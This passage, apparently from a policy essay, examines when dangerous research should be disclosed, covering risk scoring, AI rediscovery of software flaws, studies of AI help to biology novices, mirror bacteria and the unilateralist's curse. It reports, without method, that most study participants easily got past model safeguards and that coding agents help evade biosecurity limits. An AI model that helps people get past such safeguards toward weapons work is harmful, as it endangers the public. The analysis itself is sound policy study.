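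For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact falls into the intermediate class. Managers rely mainly on the class, but they also read the written answers and weigh the benefits. They make the final decision even when they consult independent reviewers.

The invented epidemic fits this scale poorly. Its yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, gets the same likelihood score as a 15% chance, which is 1,500 times higher. Both get the lowest score because RAND merged the two lowest bands of the intelligence scale, which together run up to 20%. Managers who followed RAND's advice and calculated the expected harm directly would still have to guess the probability.

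An average can also hide a high score. Likelihood scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 average 2, which looks reassuring to anyone who hasn't read the answer that scored 5.

Better evidence may be slow to arrive, partly because of the secrecy around dangerous research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers risk breaking national security laws or treaties when they study whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons, and governments classify much of the relevant data. Researchers therefore often test people on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to guess how well the results apply to the dangerous tasks.

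Scoring can show where people disagree, even though it doesn't make their guesses more accurate. Two reviewers might both call a project risky, one because misuse seems likely and the other because it would be catastrophic. Separate scores for likelihood and severity make the difference obvious, so the reviewers know what to argue about. Scores also help managers treat similar projects alike, and a change in scores between the first form and the last may show that the team has learned something. Scores can serve these purposes even if they are wrong, as long as people remember that they are guesses.

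*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee consider five criteria before restricting a result. Its members would sign an entry in a public log stating that the restriction exists and the basic reason for it. If someone contested the decision, a second committee would review it, and at least half of its members would not have served on the first. RAND keeps its decisions internal, though it suggests that institutions might publish anonymised summaries. When the inputs are this uncertain, a written reason that other people can challenge is probably more useful than a score.

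### When AI finds the same thing

To judge how rare a result is, researchers have to predict whether other people will find it, and AI is making that harder to predict. The clearest evidence comes from software, where maintainers of widely used programs discussed on a security mailing list in April and May 2026 whether it still made sense to keep a newly reported flaw secret while they fixed it. One view was that they should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because another person who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. A Linux kernel maintainer who signs as greg k-h wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to get a fix merged.

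In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported a dozen issues to another project, OpenStack, replied in the same discussion that people were overclaiming, since nobody had called any of its reports a duplicate. These are impressions from a few projects, and differences between the projects may explain the disagreement.

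A larger test also found that many flaws are easy to rediscover. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 real flaws that their company's AI system had found in eight software projects. They then gave ten cheap models the relevant files without saying what was wrong. Over four attempts, the best model found 65 of the 95. Three inexpensive models, with twelve attempts between them, found 70 for a total of $66. The company sells this kind of analysis. Choosing the files also made the task much easier for the models, since an attacker would have to search a whole program.

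Some flaws were hard to find even with that help. When the ten models also had background notes on the code, together they still missed 11 of the 95 flaws, nine of them in programs written in C, the language of much basic internet software. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reported results for six flaws linked to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The best of three other models found two of them when given the right file. Those tests date from May, and newer models may do better. Still, a researcher with a subtle flaw in C code had more reason to think that few others could find it than one with an ordinary flaw in a web application.

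As discoveries become less rare, the case for long secrecy weakens, but faster discovery also threatens the quick repairs that made openness safe in software. Flaws reported on the code-hosting site GitHub rose fourfold in the first three months of 2026, compared with the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation's repairs as a queue. If flaws arrive faster than staff can check them, fix them and install the patches, the backlog grows and attackers have longer to use each flaw. This is a model rather than a measurement, but it shows why quick repair is the assumption in Shevlane and Dafoe's account that is most likely to fail.

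Patches can also reveal the flaws they fix. *CyberBinGym* (2026) reports that AI agents can use a released patch to help attack computers that haven't installed it, though not yet reliably. Bagnall saw this as a reason to keep coordinating repairs even if secrecy beforehand had lost much of its value. That seems sensible, because a short period of secrecy in which everyone prepares to release the patch on the same day still protects users, whereas a long one may only give other people time to find the flaw.

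In other sciences, the danger is that people who use similar models will have similar ideas. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 leading models from four companies proposed hypotheses for published studies in biology and materials science. Asking several models produced only slightly more variety than asking one model repeatedly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a study of natural-science papers in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%. A hypothesis that a chatbot readily produced is therefore probably less rare than its recipient thinks. An idea that the models seldom suggest may become rarer if fewer people explore unusual topics.

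Researchers also have to test an idea to know whether it works. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect ideas to cost almost nothing to generate, while physical experiments remain slow and expensive. They think fields where a computer can check answers may advance faster than others. Results should therefore become less rare first in areas such as software and mathematics, and more slowly in laboratory biology.

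Some biological research now happens on computers. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left the genomes of some viruses out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that such omissions slow adversaries but don't stop them, and that AI coding assistants are reducing the skill needed to get around them. But a computer's prediction about a pathogen may be wrong, so an attacker would have to test it. As predictions become easier to make, the rarest and most dangerous part of a biology paper may be the experiment that shows which prediction is true. A biologist who removes the speculative discussion from a paper but leaves in the successful test could therefore be publishing the more dangerous part.

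## Does the framework extend to the general public?

Unlike the biology student with the worrying paper, most people are not entering a profession that has disclosure norms. Whether they should follow such norms themselves is a separate question from whether researchers and governments should keep dangerous knowledge from them. The answers can differ, because someone who has no need to study infohazards may still have a strong claim to hear about a danger.

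### Should ordinary people follow the norms?

Under Convergence Analysis's test, information needs careful handling only if it is both potent and rare, and hardly anyone outside research has information that is both. Most of what people know about dangerous subjects comes from school, the news or the internet, so it isn't rare. The rare things they know, such as which office door doesn't lock, could harm only a few people. Teaching the public the guidance would also take about 28,000 working years if 50 million adults each spent an hour reading it, and it might make some of them nervous about asking a doctor how an infection spreads.

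This argument is convincing about discovering dangerous information but weaker about passing it on. Journalists count as members of the general public here because they have no professional role in the research or in the defence against its misuse. Yet a journalist can make a rare finding common by reporting something that 200 specialists know to two million people.

Social media gives many more people this power, though most of them seldom use it in a way that matters. Sharing a post that a million people have already seen adds almost nothing. People can do harm when they find something obscure on a specialist forum and make it famous, perhaps to condemn it. A short rule against reposting instructions for causing mass harm, or publicising obscure ones, covers most such cases, and people can follow it without reading Bostrom.

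AI may weaken the case for leaving the public out, which assumes that dangerous information is of little use to someone without training. If a chatbot can supply the missing expertise, more people will fall into Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, where they can apply a result they could not have discovered themselves. Two studies from February 2026 tested how much AI helps novices in biology, and their results seem to contradict each other.

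### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone, with stated goals but no instructions, and chose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and together they stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

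Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

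The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few people finished. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large benefit from AI unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much clearer benefit from AI on computer-based work. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer coding problems, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. AI raised accuracy about three and a half times,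 from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

On a test of practical problems in virology, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts.

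The two teams used AI models of the same generation, so better AI doesn't explain the gap. But they defined success differently. Participants in the computer study had to give the right answer, while those in the laboratory trial had to produce living cells and correct DNA. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on dual-use biology, cites a study that explained Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons by a similar distinction between knowledge from books and knowledge from hands-on work. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show careful technique.

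Errors also mattered more in the laboratory, where one wrong ingredient can ruin every later step, than on a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. The models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer. By contrast, some participants in the computer study already had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them.

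The computer study had an exception that matters more than its headline result: when the researchers gave participants the key published paper for a long virology task, those with AI did no better than those without it (53.4% against 58.2%). The researchers suspect that providing the paper changed the task from finding the right literature to interpreting it. They also accidentally left out some of the task's instructions, so the evidence is weak. But if their explanation is correct, a chatbot may add little once a novice has the right paper, and researchers can't leave the whole problem to AI companies.

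In mid-2025, then, AI helped untrained people understand dangerous biology more than it helped them put it into practice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and models have improved greatly since. Even so, the studies give little reason to extend disclosure norms to everybody. People who intend harm would ignore the norms, and others could probably get the same information from a chatbot as one curious person did. The responsibility falls mainly on model developers and those who publish the research. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

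Both teams had to consider whether their own results were an attention hazard. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the laboratory trial and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, one of them an AI industry body, each had a representative on the board. The computer study's team defended its paper as a warning, saying that early notice would let biosecurity specialists prepare before such abilities became common. The team also left out operational detail and reported only aggregate results.

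These are good reasons for publishing the overall finding. Publishing the figure on safeguards is harder to justify, since a would-be attacker could learn from it that trying is worthwhile, and the team doesn't discuss it separately in its statement. But an attacker could find that out in an afternoon without the figure, and publishing it gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards.

### What Zawahiri's message shows

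The most serious reason for keeping dangerous knowledge from the public is that attackers also read the news. The best-known evidence is a 1999 message in which Zawahiri said that the enemy's warnings had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons. Alan Cullison, a journalist at the *Wall Street Journal*, found the message on a computer bought in Kabul.

The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that Zawahiri may have got the idea from a television appearance by William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

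The message is better evidence than a public threat would be, because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story. But George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If Tenet is right, the American warnings only strengthened an existing interest. Zawahiri had also just read most of a book on the subject, which led him to articles in scientific journals, so he might have reached the same conclusion without any speeches. Historians also have no matching documents from the groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing. One message shows that an attention hazard can be real, but not how often public warnings have this effect or whether the warnings did more good by improving defences.

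The warnings that impressed Zawahiri were also misleading. He repeated the claim that people could make the weapons "simply with easily available materials", but al-Qaeda's programme never showed this to be true. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and the American-led invasion of 2001 forced his successor to abandon the laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money but managed to spray only a harmless strain of the kind used in vaccines.

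Strictly speaking, a false claim about how easy a weapon is to make isn't an information hazard. An accurate warning, that anthrax is deadly but that well-funded groups had failed to turn it into a weapon, would have given Zawahiri less reason to try. Such exaggeration is common. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a critique of assumptions in this field, argues that policymakers have generally portrayed bioterrorism as an imminent threat despite a lack of analysis of who might attempt it.

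### Panic, and the public's claim to a say

Officials sometimes also justify secrecy by saying that the public would panic. Research on disasters has repeatedly found that panic is rare and that people in danger usually help one another. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess therefore looked at people in authority, who may fear panic in others, cause it, or panic themselves. One of their cases was the American response to the anthrax letters of 2001. Officials who expect panic have a motive to withhold information, and people who know that officials are hiding something have more reason to be afraid.

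This work weakens the argument for secrecy as a way to prevent public panic, but not the argument for keeping information from terrorists. Clarke and Chess were writing about emergencies, and people may respond differently to a danger that is decades away. The two arguments are easy to confuse, so a ministry that refuses to discuss a pathogen should be able to say whether it is worried about attackers or about how its own citizens will react.

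People who would bear a risk can also claim a say in whether to accept it. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes a workshop that discussed Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the 1970s, when scientists had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms. At public hearings, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told researchers from Harvard and MIT to explain their work in plain English. A citizens' review board concluded that the "inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not decide the risks and benefits alone. The city passed strict rules, the state's highest court upheld them, and the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because the rules were clear. Being near Harvard and MIT surely helped too, but regulation evidently didn't drive the industry away.

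To make this decision, the residents of Cambridge needed to know what might go wrong, how likely it was, and who would benefit. They did not need a laboratory protocol. People can get the information they need from a warning, which describes a danger, whom it threatens, and what they can do about it. The public's claim to a say in such decisions gives it a claim to warnings, but seldom to recipes, which explain how to bring the danger about.

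Warnings and instructions can be hard to separate, because other experts can check a warning only if it comes with evidence, and some of that evidence may help an attacker. Leaving out instructions isn't always enough to prevent harm, since Cohen's demonstration with a bag of sugar included none and may still have done harm.

### A norm for a mass audience

Guidelines on reporting suicide show how a disclosure norm can work when the audience is the general public. The World Health Organization and many national bodies ask journalists not to describe the method in detail or write sensational headlines, and to say where readers can find help. They don't ask newspapers to hide that people die by suicide.

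The evidence behind this advice is stronger than most evidence about infohazards. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) combined the results of earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. In Vienna, suicides on the underground fell sharply after newspapers changed their coverage in 1987, though this is only one city and the drop could have had other causes. Some research also links stories about people who came through a crisis to fewer deaths, which suggests that saying nothing is not always safest.

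These guidelines apply only to the relatively few people who write for a mass audience, which makes them far more practical than teaching the whole public about infohazards. Editors could treat dangerous research in a similar way by reporting that a risk exists and what anyone is doing about it, while leaving out the method. There is no comparable proof that this would work, because biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure the effect of news coverage. The readers at risk also differ. Many people in a suicidal crisis will accept help, so coverage can direct them to a helpline, but that would not deter a terrorist.

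### The decision to warn about mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of scientists had to decide whether to warn the public about mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many of the molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Nearly all life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, as do many of the predators that keep bacteria in check, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it.

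The idea of mirror bacteria was already public. Chemists had briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, but few people took it seriously because nobody could come close to making such an organism. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia and recommended mirror bacteria to America's National Science Foundation as an exciting project, and some of them won funding to begin. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the meeting.

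Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist studying biological risks with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, became worried and raised the problem with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, over dinner in February 2022. Esvelt hoped to hear that he was mistaken. Relman then raised it with ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none could reassure him. Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group challenged experts to refute the hypothesis. Kate Adamala, who had shared the original grant to work towards mirror cells, was among those convinced.

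Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations, the governments of Britain and Singapore, and research funders. They reached the Chinese government indirectly. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report.

*Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024) includes a page on why the group chose to publish. The group accepted that publication would draw attention to something destructive, and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat. But many scientists saw mirror life as a worthy goal, so well-meaning researchers would probably have created it eventually if nobody had objected. A private warning could not have reached all of those researchers and their funders, because they were scattered around the world and some had not yet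 entered the field. Someone who finds a software flaw, by contrast, can often write to a single company.

The group's other reason was that a terrorist who read the report would gain very little that was usable in the near future. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take many skilled scientists, a large budget and years of work, an effort the group compared to the Human Genome Project. Scientists could also keep the task this difficult by choosing not to develop certain components, but only if they discussed the matter before it became easier.

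This is a better warning than Cohen's, because it describes the difficulty as well as the danger. It still carries some risk, because a list of components that scientists should avoid is also a list of what someone building the organism would need. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, said in an interview quoted in Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous could start with what we've already published". But most experts think the organism is ten to thirty years away, and naming a component does little to help anyone make it. On the evidence available in 2024, the decision to publish looks right.

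The process is easier to criticize. For nearly three years, the discussion included only specialists and, later, governments and funders. John Glass, a synthetic biologist in the group, told Ornes that they were "trying to not blindside anybody", but the group did not consult the public. Some privacy made sense while the scientists still hoped to find an error. But by the autumn of 2024 they had concluded that nobody should build the organism, so the public heard about the question and the experts' answer on the same day.

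### After the warning

The *New York Times* and the *Guardian* covered the story, and no panic followed. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who had heard about the findings a few weeks early, told Zadeh, "I expected a public outcry — there wasn't." This fits the research on disasters, although indifference to a distant danger is weaker evidence than calm during an immediate one.

Specialists responded much more. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a statement, drafted around a meeting at Asilomar, that nobody should create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Major scientific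 bodies had not imposed one by February 2026, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

Two members of the original group wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. Publication doesn't fully explain this, because some researchers had changed their minds during the private discussions. The two members also argued that self-restraint would not be enough once the technology existed, since one determined group could go ahead anyway.

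Publication also let other people test the argument, and the mirror-life group invited them to do so. Secrecy would have made this much harder, and it had delayed such tests in the botulinum case. Critics pointed out that some of the sugars on the surface of natural cells already come in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems can recognise both. Fady's organisation ran computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, and listed low-risk experiments to test whether immune systems would detect the bacteria.

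### Ting Zhu's objection

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks people alarmed by mirror organisms have moved too quickly towards restricting basic research. Zhu (2025) argues in a *Nature* commentary that these organisms are well beyond present-day science and should not be confused with mirror molecules. Zhu's laboratory took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, and is still years from success. A mirror bacterium would need hundreds to thousands of different components, correctly folded and assembled, and nobody has built even an ordinary living cell from its parts.

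Mirror molecules could be useful as medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly and reacts to them mildly. Zhu compares a moratorium now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He prefers rules that governments update as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell. Because a mirror cell would be much harder to make, he expects there would still be time to act after that checkpoint.

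Zhu has a professional stake in the answer, since a ban that covered ribosomes would end one of his main projects, but he also knows better than almost anyone how hard the work is. He mostly objects to restrictions, and agrees that a ban on creating dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial. His main point supports the decision to publish, because the further an organism is from being created, the less an attacker can do with a warning about it.

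Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, objects more directly to the warning. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that he was unconvinced by an alarm raised so far in advance and expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly in nature. If he is right, the warning cost some research money and caused some worry, but waiting to raise it could have led to a permanent loss if he is wrong.

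It is harder to tell whether Zhu's checkpoint would come early enough. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that there are few reliable early signs, so rules that wait for milestones offer little protection. Zhu names a milestone, and scientists would probably announce an achievement that large. But a checkpoint works only if governments have agreed beforehand what they will do when someone reaches it, which is a reason to start the discussion now, whoever is right about the timing.

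### Telling the public

Kalra and colleagues at RAND also reject secrecy about mirror life. The materials and skills are available around the world, so no government could keep the subject to itself. Secrecy would also be dangerous, because a country that hides its work gives its rivals reason to suspect a weapon and start work of their own. This argument applies less well to a single laboratory result, which one team can keep secret for a while.

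A companion RAND paper considers what governments should say. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, note that few people outside specialist circles have heard of the subject, and that governments have not yet developed a strategy for explaining it. They argue that governments should lead, and propose five principles:

- make the information accessible;
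- be transparent;
- use analogies carefully;
- tailor messages to particular audiences;
- anticipate objections, misunderstandings and inaccuracies.

The advice on analogies is more important than it may seem. Comparing mirror bacteria to gloves explains why an immune system might miss them. The phrase "space invader", which a French scientist used when speaking to Zadeh, conveys how strange they are but omits the decades of work still needed to make them. Cohen's bag of sugar was also an analogy, and it came from a government that was leading the communication. It was accessible and memorable, but it made a weapon that well-funded groups had failed to produce seem easy to make. People planning messages about mirror life could usefully consider how someone seeking a weapon, as Zawahiri was, would interpret them.

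All five principles concern how governments inform people, but none gives people a say. The organisers of the workshop that Gillum and colleagues describe polled about 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and officials. Of those polled, 36% said they didn't know how risky it would be to create mirror life. On whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating it, 42% were unsure, 31% were against and 27% were in favour. Yet 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation. The respondents had chosen to attend, so the figures don't represent all experts, but they suggest that much of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept for the sake of new medicines. Immunologists can't decide that for everyone else, and governments probably have time to hold hearings like Cambridge's before they write the rules.

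## Why one researcher's judgement is not enough

Dozens of scientists discussed mirror bacteria privately before the public heard about the danger. Any one of them could have announced it, and the others could not have taken the announcement back. A dangerous finding is often known to several people, and it becomes public as soon as one of them decides that it should.

When many people can each take a step alone, the one who takes it is likely to be the one who most overrates it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is a sports team planning a surprise party for its coach, which fails if a single player thinks the coach would rather know. Another is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept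 it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publishing was a mistake.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that N people hold the same result, and that its release would have a true value V for the world, which is negative if the release would do more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each person estimates it and releases the result if their estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent, so knowing one person's error wouldn't help predict anyone else's. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

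If the release is harmful, a person makes the wrong choice only when their error is larger than −V, which is enough to push the estimate above zero. The chance that one person avoids this is F(−V), and the chance that all N people avoid it is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that someone releases the result is therefore:

1 − F(−V)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1), then F(1) is about 0.84, so one person acting alone would wrongly release the result 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 58% with five people and about 82% with ten, even though each person is just as careful as before.

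Nobody in this model is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be too low as too high. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from it. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The winner may have paid too much, since none of the other bidders thought the item was worth that price (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

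### Three remedies and what they assume

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy is for the researchers to talk to one another. If the five people in the example averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58% to about 1%. This assumes that they can find one another and that discussion will lead them to agree, but it often doesn't. Talking is especially awkward for infohazards, because the dispute may be about whether to tell the others at all.

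People can also correct their own estimates without contacting anyone. A sensible bidder offers less than the item seems to be worth, because winning means having made the highest guess. A researcher can likewise ask what it would mean if everyone else with the same result had decided against releasing it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when harmful and useful releases are equally common. If four people hold the result, each should release it only if their estimate of V is above 1, instead of above zero. When V is −1, that rule cuts the chance that someone wrongly releases the result from 50% to 9%. When V is +1, someone still releases it 94% of the time.

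To apply the rule, people need to know roughly how many others have the result and how reliable everyone's estimates are. They also need the others to follow the rule. If one of the four ignores it and acts on any estimate above zero, the chance of a mistake rises from 9% to 21%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations for real decisions, where the value of a release is rarely a single number.

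The remaining approach is to defer to the group, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." Researchers can still believe the group is wrong, as long as they don't act on that belief. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards release, though it would leave the group exposed to that person's errors. A majority vote does better. Researchers who can't communicate can imagine a vote, and release the research only if they think most of the others would. That assumes they can guess what the others think, and people tend to overestimate how many agree with them.

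Researchers can also defer to existing laws and institutions, but national laws may only shift the unilateralist's curse from researchers to countries, since the country most in favour of a line of research is likely to be the one that permits it. Holding an actual vote requires deciding who can take part. A vote limited to those able to release the result would exclude scientists who thought the research was a bad idea and never started it, as well as everyone else who would bear the risk.

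### When one person can block a release

The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block a release. Suppose that V is +1, so the release would be useful, but any of five people can stop it. It goes ahead only if all five estimates are above zero, which happens 42% of the time. The group therefore suppresses a useful result 58% of the time, as often as it would release a harmful one if any one of them could publish it alone. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The same problem arises when a paper needs approval from every co-author, manager and funder.

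The table applies the same assumptions to four ways in which five people might decide.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful result (V = −1) comes out | Chance that a useful result (V = +1) comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can release it | 58% | almost 100% |
| One person, chosen arbitrarily | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| Anyone can block it | almost 0% | 42% |

The argument can also favour disclosure. Under the principle of conformity, a lone objector should give way if most of the people who hold a result think it should be made public. A laboratory that cites the curse to justify giving every manager a veto has misunderstood it, because a veto lets one objector overrule the majority.

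Bostrom and colleagues also consider the historical objection that mavericks have done much good by acting against their peers' wishes. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result. One reply is that the public should have had a vote too. Another is that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the others. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the unilateralist's curse may have done good overall in periods when scholars were far too deferential, because it counteracted their deference.

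They suspect that modern science has little of that deference left, since it rewards people for being original and being first. That is probably true of most fields, but less true of the part of biosecurity where people tell newcomers to avoid the subject. Newcomers there already have strong reasons to say nothing, and advice to conform would add to them.

### When people make the same mistakes

The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest part of the model. Researchers in one field have read the same papers and often trained in the same laboratories, so they will be wrong about some of the same things. If they all made identical errors, the chance of a harmful release would be 16% whatever the size of the group. A more realistic assumption might be a correlation of 0.5, which means that half of the variation in their errors comes from a shared source. The curse is then weaker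 but still serious, with the chance of a harmful release at about 41% with five people and 54% with ten, compared with 58% and 82% if the errors are independent.

Shared errors do more damage to the remedies. With the same correlation, a majority of five would approve a harmful release about 11% of the time, instead of 3%, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters have made. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise warns that the case for individual correction fails if people's errors aren't independent.

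*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, another post on the forum, imagines a population in which 90% of people follow one guru and the rest follow many different ones. Anything the main guru dislikes looks "unilateral", even if the other 10% all agree that he is wrong. Their agreement may be better evidence than the majority's, because they reached it separately. The post shows that counting how many people agree is a poor way to apply the principle of conformity, though it doesn't refute the curse. If a researcher's hundred colleagues all took their view from one influential paper, their agreement should count as closer to one opinion than to a hundred.

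### The horsepox decisions

The case people most often discuss in connection with the curse began at the University of Alberta in Canada. By the summer of 2016, the virologists David Evans and Ryan Noyce had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't cause disease in people, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, which a vaccination campaign had eradicated by 1980. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Critics feared that the work would make it easier for someone to bring smallpox back.

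Evans did consult people beforehand. In 2015, while serving on a World Health Organization (WHO) working group on DNA technology and smallpox, he declared that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in making a pox virus. His university's biosafety office approved the experiment. American rules on dual-use research didn't apply, because the work was done in Canada, the funding was private and horsepox wasn't on the list of agents that required review. According to NTI, there was no clear or routine process for weighing the risks before publication.

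NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) reports that in 2014 Evans traced a natural sample of horsepox to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which told him how to request it. He didn't pursue it, partly because he feared that an old restriction on the sample might prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, told NPR that he hadn't known the sample was available and wouldn't have wanted to make the virus if he had. Evans thought they had discussed it. If Lederman's account is right, a fuller conversation between the two men might have stopped the project.

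In November 2016 Evans, a member of the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, told the committee that the virus already existed. The item was a late addition to the agenda. Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist attending his first meeting, called it "a unilateral act". The journal *Science* brought the news to a wider audience in July 2017, and some scientists were unsurprised. "This shouldn't surprise anyone," the virologist Paul Duprex said in CIDRAP News' *Canadian group creates poxvirus, prompting dual-use discussion*.

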